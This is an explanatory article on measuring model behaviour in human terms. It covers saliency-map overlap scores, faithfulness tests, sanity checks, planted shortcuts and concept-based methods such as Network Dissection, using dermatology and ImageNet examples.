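# Quantifying machine-learning model behaviour in terms humans can understand: methods, definitions and validation

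## What it means to measure a model in human terms

Measuring a machine-learning model in human terms means expressing what the model does, or what it relies on, as a number a person can read and check. The number may be the share of an image classifier's evidence that a doctor also marked, the degree to which a network uses a concept such as "striped", or the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Most of this work grew out of interpretability research. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human understands. This definition is common, but the field never settled on it, as Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*.

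### A doctor's question about a classifier

A classifier receives a dermoscopic image (a magnified photograph of the skin) and outputs a probability of melanoma. It scores well on test images, but a dermatologist wants to know whether it "looks at" the lesion, that is, whether the lesion's pixels drive its output.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a neural network approved as a medical device for the European market and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The investigators photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without gentian violet, the ink surgeons use to mark skin. The network correctly classed 84.1% of the moles as benign without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 moles to 58. Heatmaps highlighted the ink, and the investigators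 suspect that it had appeared mostly beside melanomas in the training images. When they cropped the images to the lesion, false alarms fell to 3. That is fewer than the 17 on unmarked skin, so something around the lesions may have caused false alarms even without ink, though cropping also makes the lesion fill more of the frame.

Accuracy cannot settle the dermatologist's question, because a classifier can score well without seeing the lesion. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on images from which they had removed increasing amounts of medically useful content. In the most extreme version, a black square hid the lesion and about 70% of the picture. The networks still scored above the benchmark that 157 German dermatologists had set on intact images, an AUC of 67%. (AUC is the chance that the classifier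 rates a random melanoma above a random benign lesion, so guessing gives 50%.) The comparison is not a fair one, because the dermatologists had judged a different set of images, and a clinic would not use a network trained on black squares. But the result shows that the datasets contain enough information outside the lesion for a classifier to score well above chance. Relying on a shortcut can also have little effect on accuracy, as in a case reported in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025).

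A dermatologist could next look at a heatmap, an overlay that colours the pixels that mattered most. Donde (2026), in *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification*, tried this on a classifier with 90.22% accuracy, on a dataset where always answering "not melanoma" would be right about 82% of the time. Donde produced heatmaps for 40 images with three different methods and sorted them by eye. The heatmap lay off the lesion in 17 of the 40 images with Grad-CAM, 11 with RISE and 4 with Sobol'. For the 20 true melanomas alone, the counts were 9, 1 and 0. One person did all the sorting and the sample is small, but the network and the images were the same each time, and the three methods would have given the dermatologist different answers about which pixels mattered.

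Even a perfect heatmap would cover only one image, and Donde's dataset has 25,331 images. Analysts using single heatmaps must either inspect them all, which is rarely feasible, or choose some. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) warn in *Shared Interest* that this choice tends to be ad hoc and biased. In their case study, a dermatologist decided to discard a melanoma model after seeing how often it relied on the background.

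### Evidence, reference, rule

Turning the dermatologist's question into a number requires *model evidence* (something recorded from the model), a *human reference* (something supplied by people) and a *comparison rule* (a formula that combines the two).

Suppose a heatmap method marks 1,000 pixels as the most important in a picture, and a dermatologist has outlined the lesion. The marked pixels are the model evidence, and the outline is the human reference. If the comparison rule is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and 400 do, the score is 0.4. After scoring every image this way, researchers can average the scores, or sort the images so that the dermatologist starts with the lowest-scoring ones.

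Each ingredient affects the result. Using Grad-CAM instead of Sobol' would change the evidence, and drawing a larger outline would change the reference. The rule matters as much. If the lesion covers 2,000 pixels and the score is the share of the lesion that the heatmap marked, the same picture scores 0.2. So calling a model "human-aligned" means little without stating which human reference it matched and under which rule.

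Very different measures fit the same scheme:

| Question | Model evidence | Human reference | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier look at the lesion? | Pixels that a heatmap method marks | A dermatologist's outline | Share of marked pixels inside the outline |
| Does the network use the concept "striped"? | Values inside the network | Pictures that people call striped | Change in output when those values move towards the ones typical of striped pictures |
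| Does an explanation help people predict the model? | The model's outputs and an explanation | People's guesses at the outputs | Correct guesses with the explanation, minus correct guesses without it |
| How long a task can the system complete? | Successes and failures on tasks | Time that skilled people need | Task length at which the system succeeds half the time |

### The basic terms

A *saliency method* is a procedure that scores how important each input feature, such as a pixel or word, was to a model's output. One common method calculates how much the output would change if each feature changed slightly, and ranks the features by the result. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés. If the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" gets a high score, the hiring recommendation may rest on a harmful bias.

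An *activation* is the numerical value that a unit or layer in a network produces for a given input. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez imagines a unit whose activation is high when a record contains "patient age 72". The unit might be responding to age, to risk factors in general, or to any number above 50. Calling it an "age unit" is a guess until someone tests it on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few.

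A *concept* is a category or property that people can name, such as a ruler, a band-aid or an ink mark. It is hard to attach the name to the right thing inside a network. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), the images that scored highest for "purpura" (purple spots from bleeding under the skin) showed blue and purple ink. The researchers confirmed that the score was responding to ink by adding ink dots to pictures of plain skin. A score can also be high for a concept that the model does not use. *ICON decomposition* (2026) inserted a microscope-lens artifact into skin images at controlled rates and found that two established kinds of concept score flagged artifacts that the model had never learned.

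*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. *Plausibility* is the degree to which it looks right to people. For the network that mistook ink for a sign of melanoma, "irregular border, uneven colour" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation. "Purple ink near the left edge" would be faithful, but no dermatologist would accept it as a reason. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, regard confusing the two as dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

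They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject human-provided labels as a test of faithfulness. The score of 0.4 for agreement between a heatmap and a dermatologist's outline is therefore informative about the model only to the extent that the heatmap is faithful, and the score cannot show whether it is. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly important words and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected similar variation, because an explanation simplifies the model and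 so must go wrong on some inputs. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

*Simulatability* is how well someone can predict a model's outputs, usually compared with and without an explanation. If a volunteer correctly predicts a classifier's verdict on 12 of 20 photographs unaided, and a comparable volunteer predicts 15 with heatmaps, accuracy is 15 percentage points higher with the heatmaps. Predictions are scored against the model's verdict even when that verdict is wrong, so a volunteer who has worked out that ink in a photograph triggers a melanoma verdict will also predict the resulting false alarms.

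### Where the agenda comes from

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged interpretability largely by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They agreed that humans should be the judges, but the standard gave no way to determine whether a model that uses few input features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples. They also argued that people need explanations because some goals cannot be stated completely in formal terms. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail, or every form of unfairness. Explanations let people see what the formal statement leaves out. To make the study of interpretability more rigorous, Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three kinds of evaluation.

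*Application-grounded* evaluation has real users perform the real task. Dermatologists would diagnose patients with the help of the classifier's explanations, and the researcher would count the errors the dermatologists catch. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people would help. This method directly tests whether the explanations serve their purpose, but it is expensive.

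*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, they predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they say how the input would have to change to change the output. Simulatability studies developed from these two simulation tasks.

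*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without experiments with people. It is cheap and quick, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. They left open which proxies suit which applications, and asked that the evaluation match the claim, so researchers who claim to help doctors should run tests with doctors, or at least with people on a closely related task.

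The overlap between heatmap and outline uses human data, but nobody takes part in an experiment when the score is computed, so it is best classed as functionally-grounded. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) likewise did not count a comparison with human annotations alone as a test with people. Its search found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested such tests. Only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. The keyword filter must have missed some studies, but as Suh, Hurley and colleagues point out, even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. Eight years after the call for rigour, most of the field still relied on stand-ins for human tests that few people had checked.

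Another, more modest source of the wish to measure models in human terms is *Shared Interest*, a method that Angie Boggust, then a graduate student at MIT, and her colleagues developed to score the match between saliency and human annotations. Boggust wanted to see patterns across a whole dataset, whereas heatmaps show one decision at a time. A 2022 MIT News article about the method, *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?*, closes with her hope that the research will inspire more work that quantifies model behaviour in ways that make sense to humans. She also cautioned that such scores inherit any bias or inaccuracy in the underlying saliency methods.

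Fazl Barez's research agenda, written at Oxford in 2026, sets a stricter standard for what it takes to "make sense". He imagines a general practitioner who doubts a model's advice against surgery. Being told that "neurons 4523 and 4891 in layer 15" were responsible would not help her. She could use an explanation that the model gave the patient's age, 72, more weight than his strong vital signs, because she can judge whether that is wrong for this patient. Barez proposes measuring explanations by how many planted errors experts catch when using them, how fast they catch them, and how often they raise false alarms. The proposal has no results yet.

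It is also open to an objection that Jacovi and Goldberg had already raised. They imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would catch more errors with it, though it reveals nothing about how the model works. The heatmap would pass a test based only on error detection, but it should fail Barez's second check, which is to change whatever the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes as predicted. Both checks seem necessary, since an explanation can be true of the model and still useless to a doctor.

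Researchers have to answer three questions before a GP could rely on such numbers. The first is which quantities they can compute, and from which evidence and human reference. The second is what "reasoning like a human" could mean, since a model might use the same pixels as a dermatologist but group diseases differently or do poorly on different cases. The third is how anyone would know that a measure is right, since there is no independent record of why a model produced its output to check the measure against.

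## Comparing the evidence a model uses with the evidence people mark

Shared Interest, a method by Boggust and colleagues, has three scores for the overlap between the marked pixels and a person's outline, which differ only in what they divide the overlap by. One is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline. In the melanoma example, where a dermatologist drew the outline, this score is 0.4.

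### Three scores for one overlap

Let S be the set of input features that a saliency method marks as important to the output, and G the set that people marked. For a photograph, G might be the pixels inside a box around the labelled object. For a beer review, it might be the sentences about aroma. If |G∩S| is the number of features in both sets and |G∪S| the number in at least one, the scores are:

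- IoU (intersection over union) = |G∩S| / |G∪S|
- Ground truth coverage = |G∩S| / |G|
- Saliency coverage = |G∩S| / |S|

Suppose G contains 100 pixels, S contains 80, and they share 60. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels. IoU is 60/120 = 0.5, ground truth coverage is 60/100 = 0.6, and saliency coverage is 60/80 = 0.75. If the saliency method correctly identifies the pixels the model used, people had marked three quarters of them, and the model used 60% of the marked region.

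IoU is the strictest of the three scores because it can never exceed either of the other two. But it doesn't distinguish between kinds of mismatch. IoU is 0.5 if the salient pixels are exactly half of the object, and also if they are the whole object plus an equally large area of background. The coverage scores separate these cases. Saliency coverage is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, while ground truth coverage is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second.

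None of the formulas corrects for chance. If a box fills 60% of a photograph, pixels scattered at random over it would have a saliency coverage of about 0.6. The same score would be much harder to get by chance on a small lesion in a large image.

### Turning a heatmap into a set

Most saliency methods give every input feature a number, so an analyst has to decide which features count as salient. For plain gradients (the effect of a slight change in each pixel), Boggust and colleagues kept the pixels that scored more than one standard deviation above the image's mean. For LIME, they divided each image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and kept the five that most supported the prediction. LIME estimates this support by hiding random patches, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple model to the results. For text, they added words in order of importance until those words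 alone let the model make its prediction with 85% confidence.

The cut-off can change the result considerably. In the worked example, a stricter cut-off might leave 40 salient pixels, of which 36 lie in G, and a looser one might leave 200, of which 90 do:

| Cut-off | Salient pixels | Shared with G | Saliency coverage | Ground truth coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
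| Original | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Loose | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The model, the heatmap and the annotation are the same in every row, but the model seems to use only part of the object with the strict cut-off, and the object plus a lot of background with the loose one.

A cut-off that keeps a fixed share of pixels also limits ground truth coverage. If an analyst keeps the top 5% and the object fills half the image, coverage cannot exceed 0.1, however well the heatmap matches the object. Scores also depend on the saliency method. Grad-CAM, which is computed from a late layer, highlights solid regions, and these often score higher than the scattered pixels that plain gradients produce. Boggust and colleagues therefore advise comparing scores only within one saliency method and one cut-off. A saliency coverage of 0.7 in one paper and 0.5 in another is not evidence that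 the first model is better aligned with people.

### Eight patterns of agreement and error

The scores are more useful when combined with whether the prediction was correct. Boggust and colleagues sorted images and reviews by score, looked for recurring behaviour, and refined their definitions on further models and datasets, arriving at eight patterns. The examples below use images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and LIME as the saliency method.

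| Pattern | Score profile | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | High IoU | Correct | Almost every pixel in the box around a trailer truck is salient |
| Sufficient subset | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Correct | "Tractor", mainly from the tyre |
| Sufficient context | Low IoU | Correct | "Snowmobile", from a helmet |
| Context dependent | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Correct | "Streetcar", from the vehicle and the tracks |
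| Confuser | High IoU | Wrong | A picture labelled "moped" becomes "motor scooter" |
| Insufficient subset | High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Wrong | A shopping cart with two dogs in it becomes "whippet", from the dogs' faces |
| Distractor | Low IoU | Wrong | A moped becomes "church", from a church behind it |
| Context confusion | High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Wrong | A trailer truck becomes "harvester", partly from the field beside it |

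"High" and "low" have no fixed values, so analysts must choose thresholds from the distribution of scores they obtain. The definitions also overlap, because low ground truth coverage forces IoU to be low, and so a "sufficient subset" image also meets the stated condition for "sufficient context". An image with middling scores may fit no pattern. The patterns are better treated as filters for finding images worth inspecting than as a classification of everything the model does.

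They also do not show whether the model or the annotation is wrong. In the moped example, the model used the right part of the picture and gave a reasonable answer, so the problem is more likely to be the label. A "sufficient subset" result may mean that the model relies on too little, such as a tyre that other vehicles also have, or that the annotators marked too much, such as words like "the" and "of" in a sentence about a beer's aroma. A separate difficulty with calling the top row "human aligned" is that a box drawn around an object need not represent how a person recognises it.

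### Three small case studies

The dermatologist discarded the melanoma model after spending 30 minutes with a prototype that could filter and sort images by score and pattern. During the session, the researchers showed him examples of each pattern, asked open-ended questions, and let him suggest what to examine next. They had trained the network themselves, for only four passes through the data, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on benign lesions) was 82.2%.

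The human-aligned cases gave him some trust in the model. He was less comfortable when it used only part of a lesion and ignored other parts with cancerous features. Salient skin around the lesion would lower saliency coverage, but it interested him because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented border and the model might be detecting changes that doctors miss. He therefore did not treat every departure from the outline as an error. He changed his mind about the model because of the number of images in which it relied on unrelated skin or on artefacts. In that dataset the artefacts occurred only in benign images, so they were a good cue, but in a clinic they could just as well appear beside a melanoma.

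The other interview was with a machine-learning researcher who helped develop Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a saliency method that looks for a small set of words that is enough for a confident prediction. The researcher spent 45 minutes using Shared Interest to revisit a model that predicts a reviewer's rating of a beer's appearance from the text of the review. Most reviews had high saliency coverage. The researcher found that some correct predictions rested on the single word "beautiful", which is positive but not specific to appearance. Some correct predictions with low overlap were for reviews that annotators had marked incompletely or wrongly, which the researcher had never noticed when skimming an unsorted file.

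The researcher also took the high saliency coverage as reassurance about SIS itself, which is a weaker inference. High coverage would support SIS if the model were already known to use the right words, but the researcher was partly trying to find that out. A saliency method that always picked appearance words would have high coverage even on a model that did not use them.

The remaining case study had no outside participant. Boggust and colleagues took one photograph, labelled "otterhound", that also showed a person and a stone wall. They computed a saliency map for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, manually marked a region, and listed the classes whose maps overlapped it most. Marking the dog's face and body returned three other dog breeds, and marking only its snout still returned breeds. Marking the person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". ImageNet has no "hand" class,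 and marking the person's hand returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", perhaps because hands often appear in pictures of those objects. This method needs no existing annotations and can generate hypotheses such as "the classifier uses hands to recognise cleavers". Testing that hypothesis would require pictures of cleavers with and without hands.

Two interviews and one photograph can show that the method is usable and that it brings up problems worth investigating. Neither interview had a comparison group using ordinary heatmaps, so they do not measure how much the sorting helped. According to MIT News, Boggust considered the method valuable because the dermatologist reached a confident decision in about half an hour. But the dermatologist's confidence does not show that the decision was correct, and the study did not independently check whether the artefacts caused the predictions.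 The discovery of wrong annotations is better supported, because anyone can confirm it by reading the reviews.

### Scoring agreement and faithfulness separately in text

Shared Interest does not measure whether the salient features affected the output. For text, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring both this and agreement with people. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets, including film reviews, factual claims and medical trial reports, in which people have marked the passages, called *rationales*, that support the right answer.

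Some of the agreement scores in DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark resemble those of Shared Interest. A passage that a model selects counts as a match if its IoU with a human rationale exceeds 0.5. For methods that give each word a continuous score, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which doesn't require choosing a cut-off. AUPRC is high when the words that people marked have the highest importance scores.

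The faithfulness scores do not use the human rationale. (For continuous scores, one version does borrow the average length of human rationales as its cut-off.) Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted answer on input x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out. Then:

- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model answers "forest" to a question with probability 0.90. When a researcher deletes the supposedly important words, the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. When the researcher keeps only those words, the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the deleted words mattered. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, since the model then loses little confidence without the other words. Readers need to check which version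 of sufficiency a paper uses, because *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the sign to make higher scores better.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can legitimately differ. If a review calls a film "dreadful" in one sentence and "awful" in another, either word may be enough for the model to classify the review as negative. An explanation that picks out only "dreadful" would then have good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because the model could still use "awful" after "dreadful" was deleted.

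DeYoung and colleagues applied several saliency methods to the same trained model, deleted increasing shares of the highest-ranked words, from 1% to 50%, and averaged the results. One of the methods used attention, the weights by which the network itself combines information from different words. On film reviews they found:

| Method | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
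|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, but deleting the words that LIME ranked highest changed the output more. LIME beat attention on both faithfulness scores on all seven datasets, while attention agreed better with people on five. On two of those five, the models performed poorly and the differences in comprehensiveness were tiny. Since the model was the same for every method, choosing attention because its highlights looked sensible would have improved the reported "alignment" without changing the model.

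A faithful explanation need not always match the human rationale. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* points out that benchmarks use human rationales as a gold standard, even though explanations similar to them may not have good sufficiency or comprehensiveness. People also disagree about which evidence to mark. On the six ERASER datasets with repeated annotations, agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

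Deletion tests can mislead because a review with missing words, or a photograph with grey patches, is unlike anything the model saw in training. The output may change because the input is strange, not because the deleted part was important. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that the results depend on how large the altered regions are, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted class or the correct one. It also describes how Hooker and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid the problem by removing the most salient features and retraining the model on the altered images. Several saliency methods then did about as well as random rankings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists comprehensiveness and sufficiency among several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness, so a method can be faithful by one measure and not by another.

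### Whether the map depends on the model

Boggust and colleagues treat the reliability of saliency methods as a separate problem. Their scores can be computed from any saliency method's output, so the scores should improve as the methods do. But they can also be computed from a map that misrepresents the evidence the model used. The overlap score would then describe the map rather than the model, and the dermatologist would be basing a decision on LIME's errors.

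Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that barely changes cannot explain what the network learned. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a saliency map of a CT scan stays the same when the diagnoses in the training data are shuffled, it does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

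Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The guided backpropagation maps showed no change when the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp transitions in an image without a trained model. Such a map can look like a sensible explanation because objects have edges.

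Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. The multiplication leaves a trace of the picture in the map whatever the weights are, so the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the signs of the values changed. Once the top layers were random, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero if the signs were kept, but stayed substantial if they were ignored. An analyst who takes absolute values before applying a cut-off therefore discards the signs, which respond most clearly to changes in the model.

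Boggust and colleagues found their eight patterns with every saliency method they tried, including guided backpropagation, and concluded that Shared Interest works with a variety of methods. But if guided backpropagation produces the same map for a trained and a random network, IoU and both coverage scores will also be the same for both networks. Each pattern also depends on whether the prediction was correct, and only that part would change. Finding the patterns with many methods shows that the scores are easy to apply, but it is not evidence that they describe the model.

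*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map should highlight that object. Guided backpropagation did so, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. In typical photographs with one central object, a trained network and an edge detector may highlight the same thing. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), however, again found that, on images, methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights. It seems reasonable to treat a failure as a warning that may depend on the data, and a pass as a minimum requirement, since a method that produced different random noise for every set of weights would also pass.

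Some applied researchers now run such checks before they trust a heatmap. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a crop-disease classifier, reports that its Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform after the researchers randomised the final layers. On 200 test images, the maps also beat a random control on two measures of whether the highlighted region is enough for the prediction. These results rule out the edge-detector problem for that model, but they do not show that the model uses the highlighted part of the leaf.

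### Planting a shortcut

A more demanding test gives the model a known reason for its answers. Researchers add a mark to every training image of one class, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the saliency map highlights it. They then have a correct answer to compare the map with, which they lack in real cases.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added it to images the model had put in other age groups. If the model changed its prediction to "pre-puberty" for more than 85% of these images, they counted it as a shortcut model. To count as normal, a model had to switch less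 than 10% of the time for every planted signal.

The researchers then scored each saliency map on its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Unrelated images score near zero on this scale, and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. For the shortcut model on hand X-rays, plain gradients scored 0.65, so the map did highlight the tag. But the normal model, which did not use the tag, scored 0.56 on the same tagged images. For the dog photographs, the normal model scored higher than the shortcut model, 0.76 to 0.71. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from the map whether the model used it. Guided backpropagation gave the closest match on the hand X-rays, 0.81, despite its failure in the 2018 tests, but it also scored 0.61 for the normal model. The tag's sharp edges may be enough to explain both scores.

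None of the saliency methods reliably found the planted signal when it was a blurred background, which is hard to see. The researchers also concluded that the maps do not reveal a model's reliance on the tag when the images lack it, which is the situation of a user who does not know what to look for. On such images, the normal and shortcut models' maps were still fairly similar with guided backpropagation (0.64 to 0.75). The similarity was weak with the other three methods (0.32 to 0.42), so someone with both models might have noticed a difference, but a user normally has only one.

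They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment. For a shortcut model, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heatmaps, whether or not participants had been told about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Only participants who had been told about possible shortcuts and saw a concept-based explanation tended to reject it, with a median rating of 2. The participants who saw heatmaps were not given overlap scores, so the study doesn't show whether sorting the images, as the dermatologist could, would have helped them.

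Results with planted shortcuts vary with the set-up. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a classifier on images in which a white corner square signals "automobile". On images with the square, the highest point of the saliency map fell on it 96% of the time for plain gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the highest point fell in that corner 56% and 92% of the time, respectively. The textbook counts the 92% in favour of Grad-CAM, because the model still depends on the corner when the square is absent. That is plausible, since a missing square is evidence against "automobile". However, a user who did not know about the square would see a map that highlights ordinary background.

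A related problem arises when researchers use similar methods to score a network's internal features instead of pixels. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared such scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. For SHAP, a widely used method, the correlation between a feature's score and the size of its effect was 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in the other. The scores therefore carry some information about the size of effects, but too little to rely on for any single feature. They also did not reliably indicate the direction of the effect.

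### When overlap becomes a training goal

Developers who want a model's evidence to overlap with human annotations may be tempted to train for it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested the effects of doing so. They placed pictures of clothes on unrelated photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background matched to each kind of garment, or a colour tint over the whole image. The human reference was a mask of the garment. Their main overlap score was the share of total saliency that falls inside the mask, a version of saliency coverage that needs no cut-off.

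Some of their training methods acted on the saliency map, either by penalising saliency outside the mask or by pushing the map to match the mask. Another used the mask to add versions of the training images that showed only the garment. The researchers then measured accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Training on the map raised the overlap score by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6. Adding the garment-only images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but raised overlap less than training on the map did, so a developer who compared the methods only by overlap would have picked one that improved accuracy less.

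The improvement in overlap also varied by saliency method. Training used plain gradients, and overlap improved under related methods such as integrated gradients, but less under LIME and SHAP, which work by altering the input. This suggests that part of the improvement came from changing how the gradients look rather than which evidence the model uses.

To measure reliance directly, without saliency maps, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each model on images that contained only the garment and on images that contained only the shortcut, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. If a model identifies 70% of garments without the shortcut and 30% from the shortcut alone, the difference is 40 points in favour of the garment. This works well when the shortcut is in a separate part of the image, but a tint also covers the garment. Tints also show a general limit of overlap scores, which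 measure only where the evidence is, so a model that classified lesions by the camera's colour cast could have a saliency coverage of 1.

In one experiment, Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their training methods on images with a corner patch that strongly predicted the label. The network became more accurate on images without the patch and relied more on the garment, and the maps highlighted the garment much more. Yet the maps became less faithful on a test that alters pixels in order of importance. The researchers think the training shifted the maps towards the garment more than it shifted the model's reliance. Before this training, the maps could be highly faithful because they highlighted the patch, and a low overlap score correctly showed that the model relied on the wrong evidence.

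These experiments used small synthetic images, and real shortcuts may behave differently. They still weaken the argument that overlap scores will improve as saliency methods do, because a developer can raise the score by changing the map while the model stays much the same. Boggust and colleagues raised the idea of repeating the randomisation tests with their own scores in future work, which would provide an easy safeguard. An analyst would compute saliency coverage for the trained model and for a copy with random weights. If the trained model scores 0.75 and the random copy 0.70, most of the apparent agreement with people does not come from what the model learned.

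## Measuring how much a network uses a human concept

A melanoma classifier that relies on the lesion may be using its colour, its texture or the shape of its border, and a heatmap can look the same in all three cases. Similarly, the beer-review model that relied on "beautiful" may have been responding to appearance or simply to praise. Pixels and words are often the wrong unit because people want to know about properties. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, asks, for example, whether the concept "woman", which may depend on the whole image, mattered to a prediction of "doctor". To answer such questions, researchers look for the concept inside the network.

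### Naming units after labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, searched for concepts in the individual units of image classifiers. Each unit they examined produces an activation map, a coarse grid of values that shows how strongly the unit responds at each place in the image. The human reference is a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them outlined to the pixel. The method has five steps:

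1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activations.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the locations above the threshold.
4. For each concept, calculate the IoU between the marked and labelled regions, over all images together.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds 0.04.

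Suppose the images contain 1,000,000 locations, so the unit marks 5,000. People labelled 20,000 locations as "lamp", and the unit marks 3,000 of those. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000, so the IoU is 3,000/22,000 = 0.14. This is a lamp unit if no other concept scores higher. If "sky" covers 200,000 locations, a unit that responded only to sky could score at most 5,000/200,000 = 0.025, which is below the 0.04 cut-off, so it would get no name. The score therefore favours concepts that take up little space. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed how many units got a name but not how networks ranked.

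To check the automatic names, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They counted only units that people had already been able to interpret. In the last of the five layers they tested, people accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of phrases that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. They attribute the low figure for automatic names in that layer to a shortage of suitable colours and textures among the labels. Some disagreements are about the level of description, as with one unit for which the method chose "chequered" and people wrote "windows".

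In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them. A following layer can undo this mixing exactly, so the network's predictions need not change. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The original units therefore line up with human concepts much better than random mixtures do, which had been in doubt. But two networks that make identical predictions can differ by 80% on this measure, so a low count may mean that a network has spread a concept over several units rather than that it lacks the concept.

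### Testing a concept with examples

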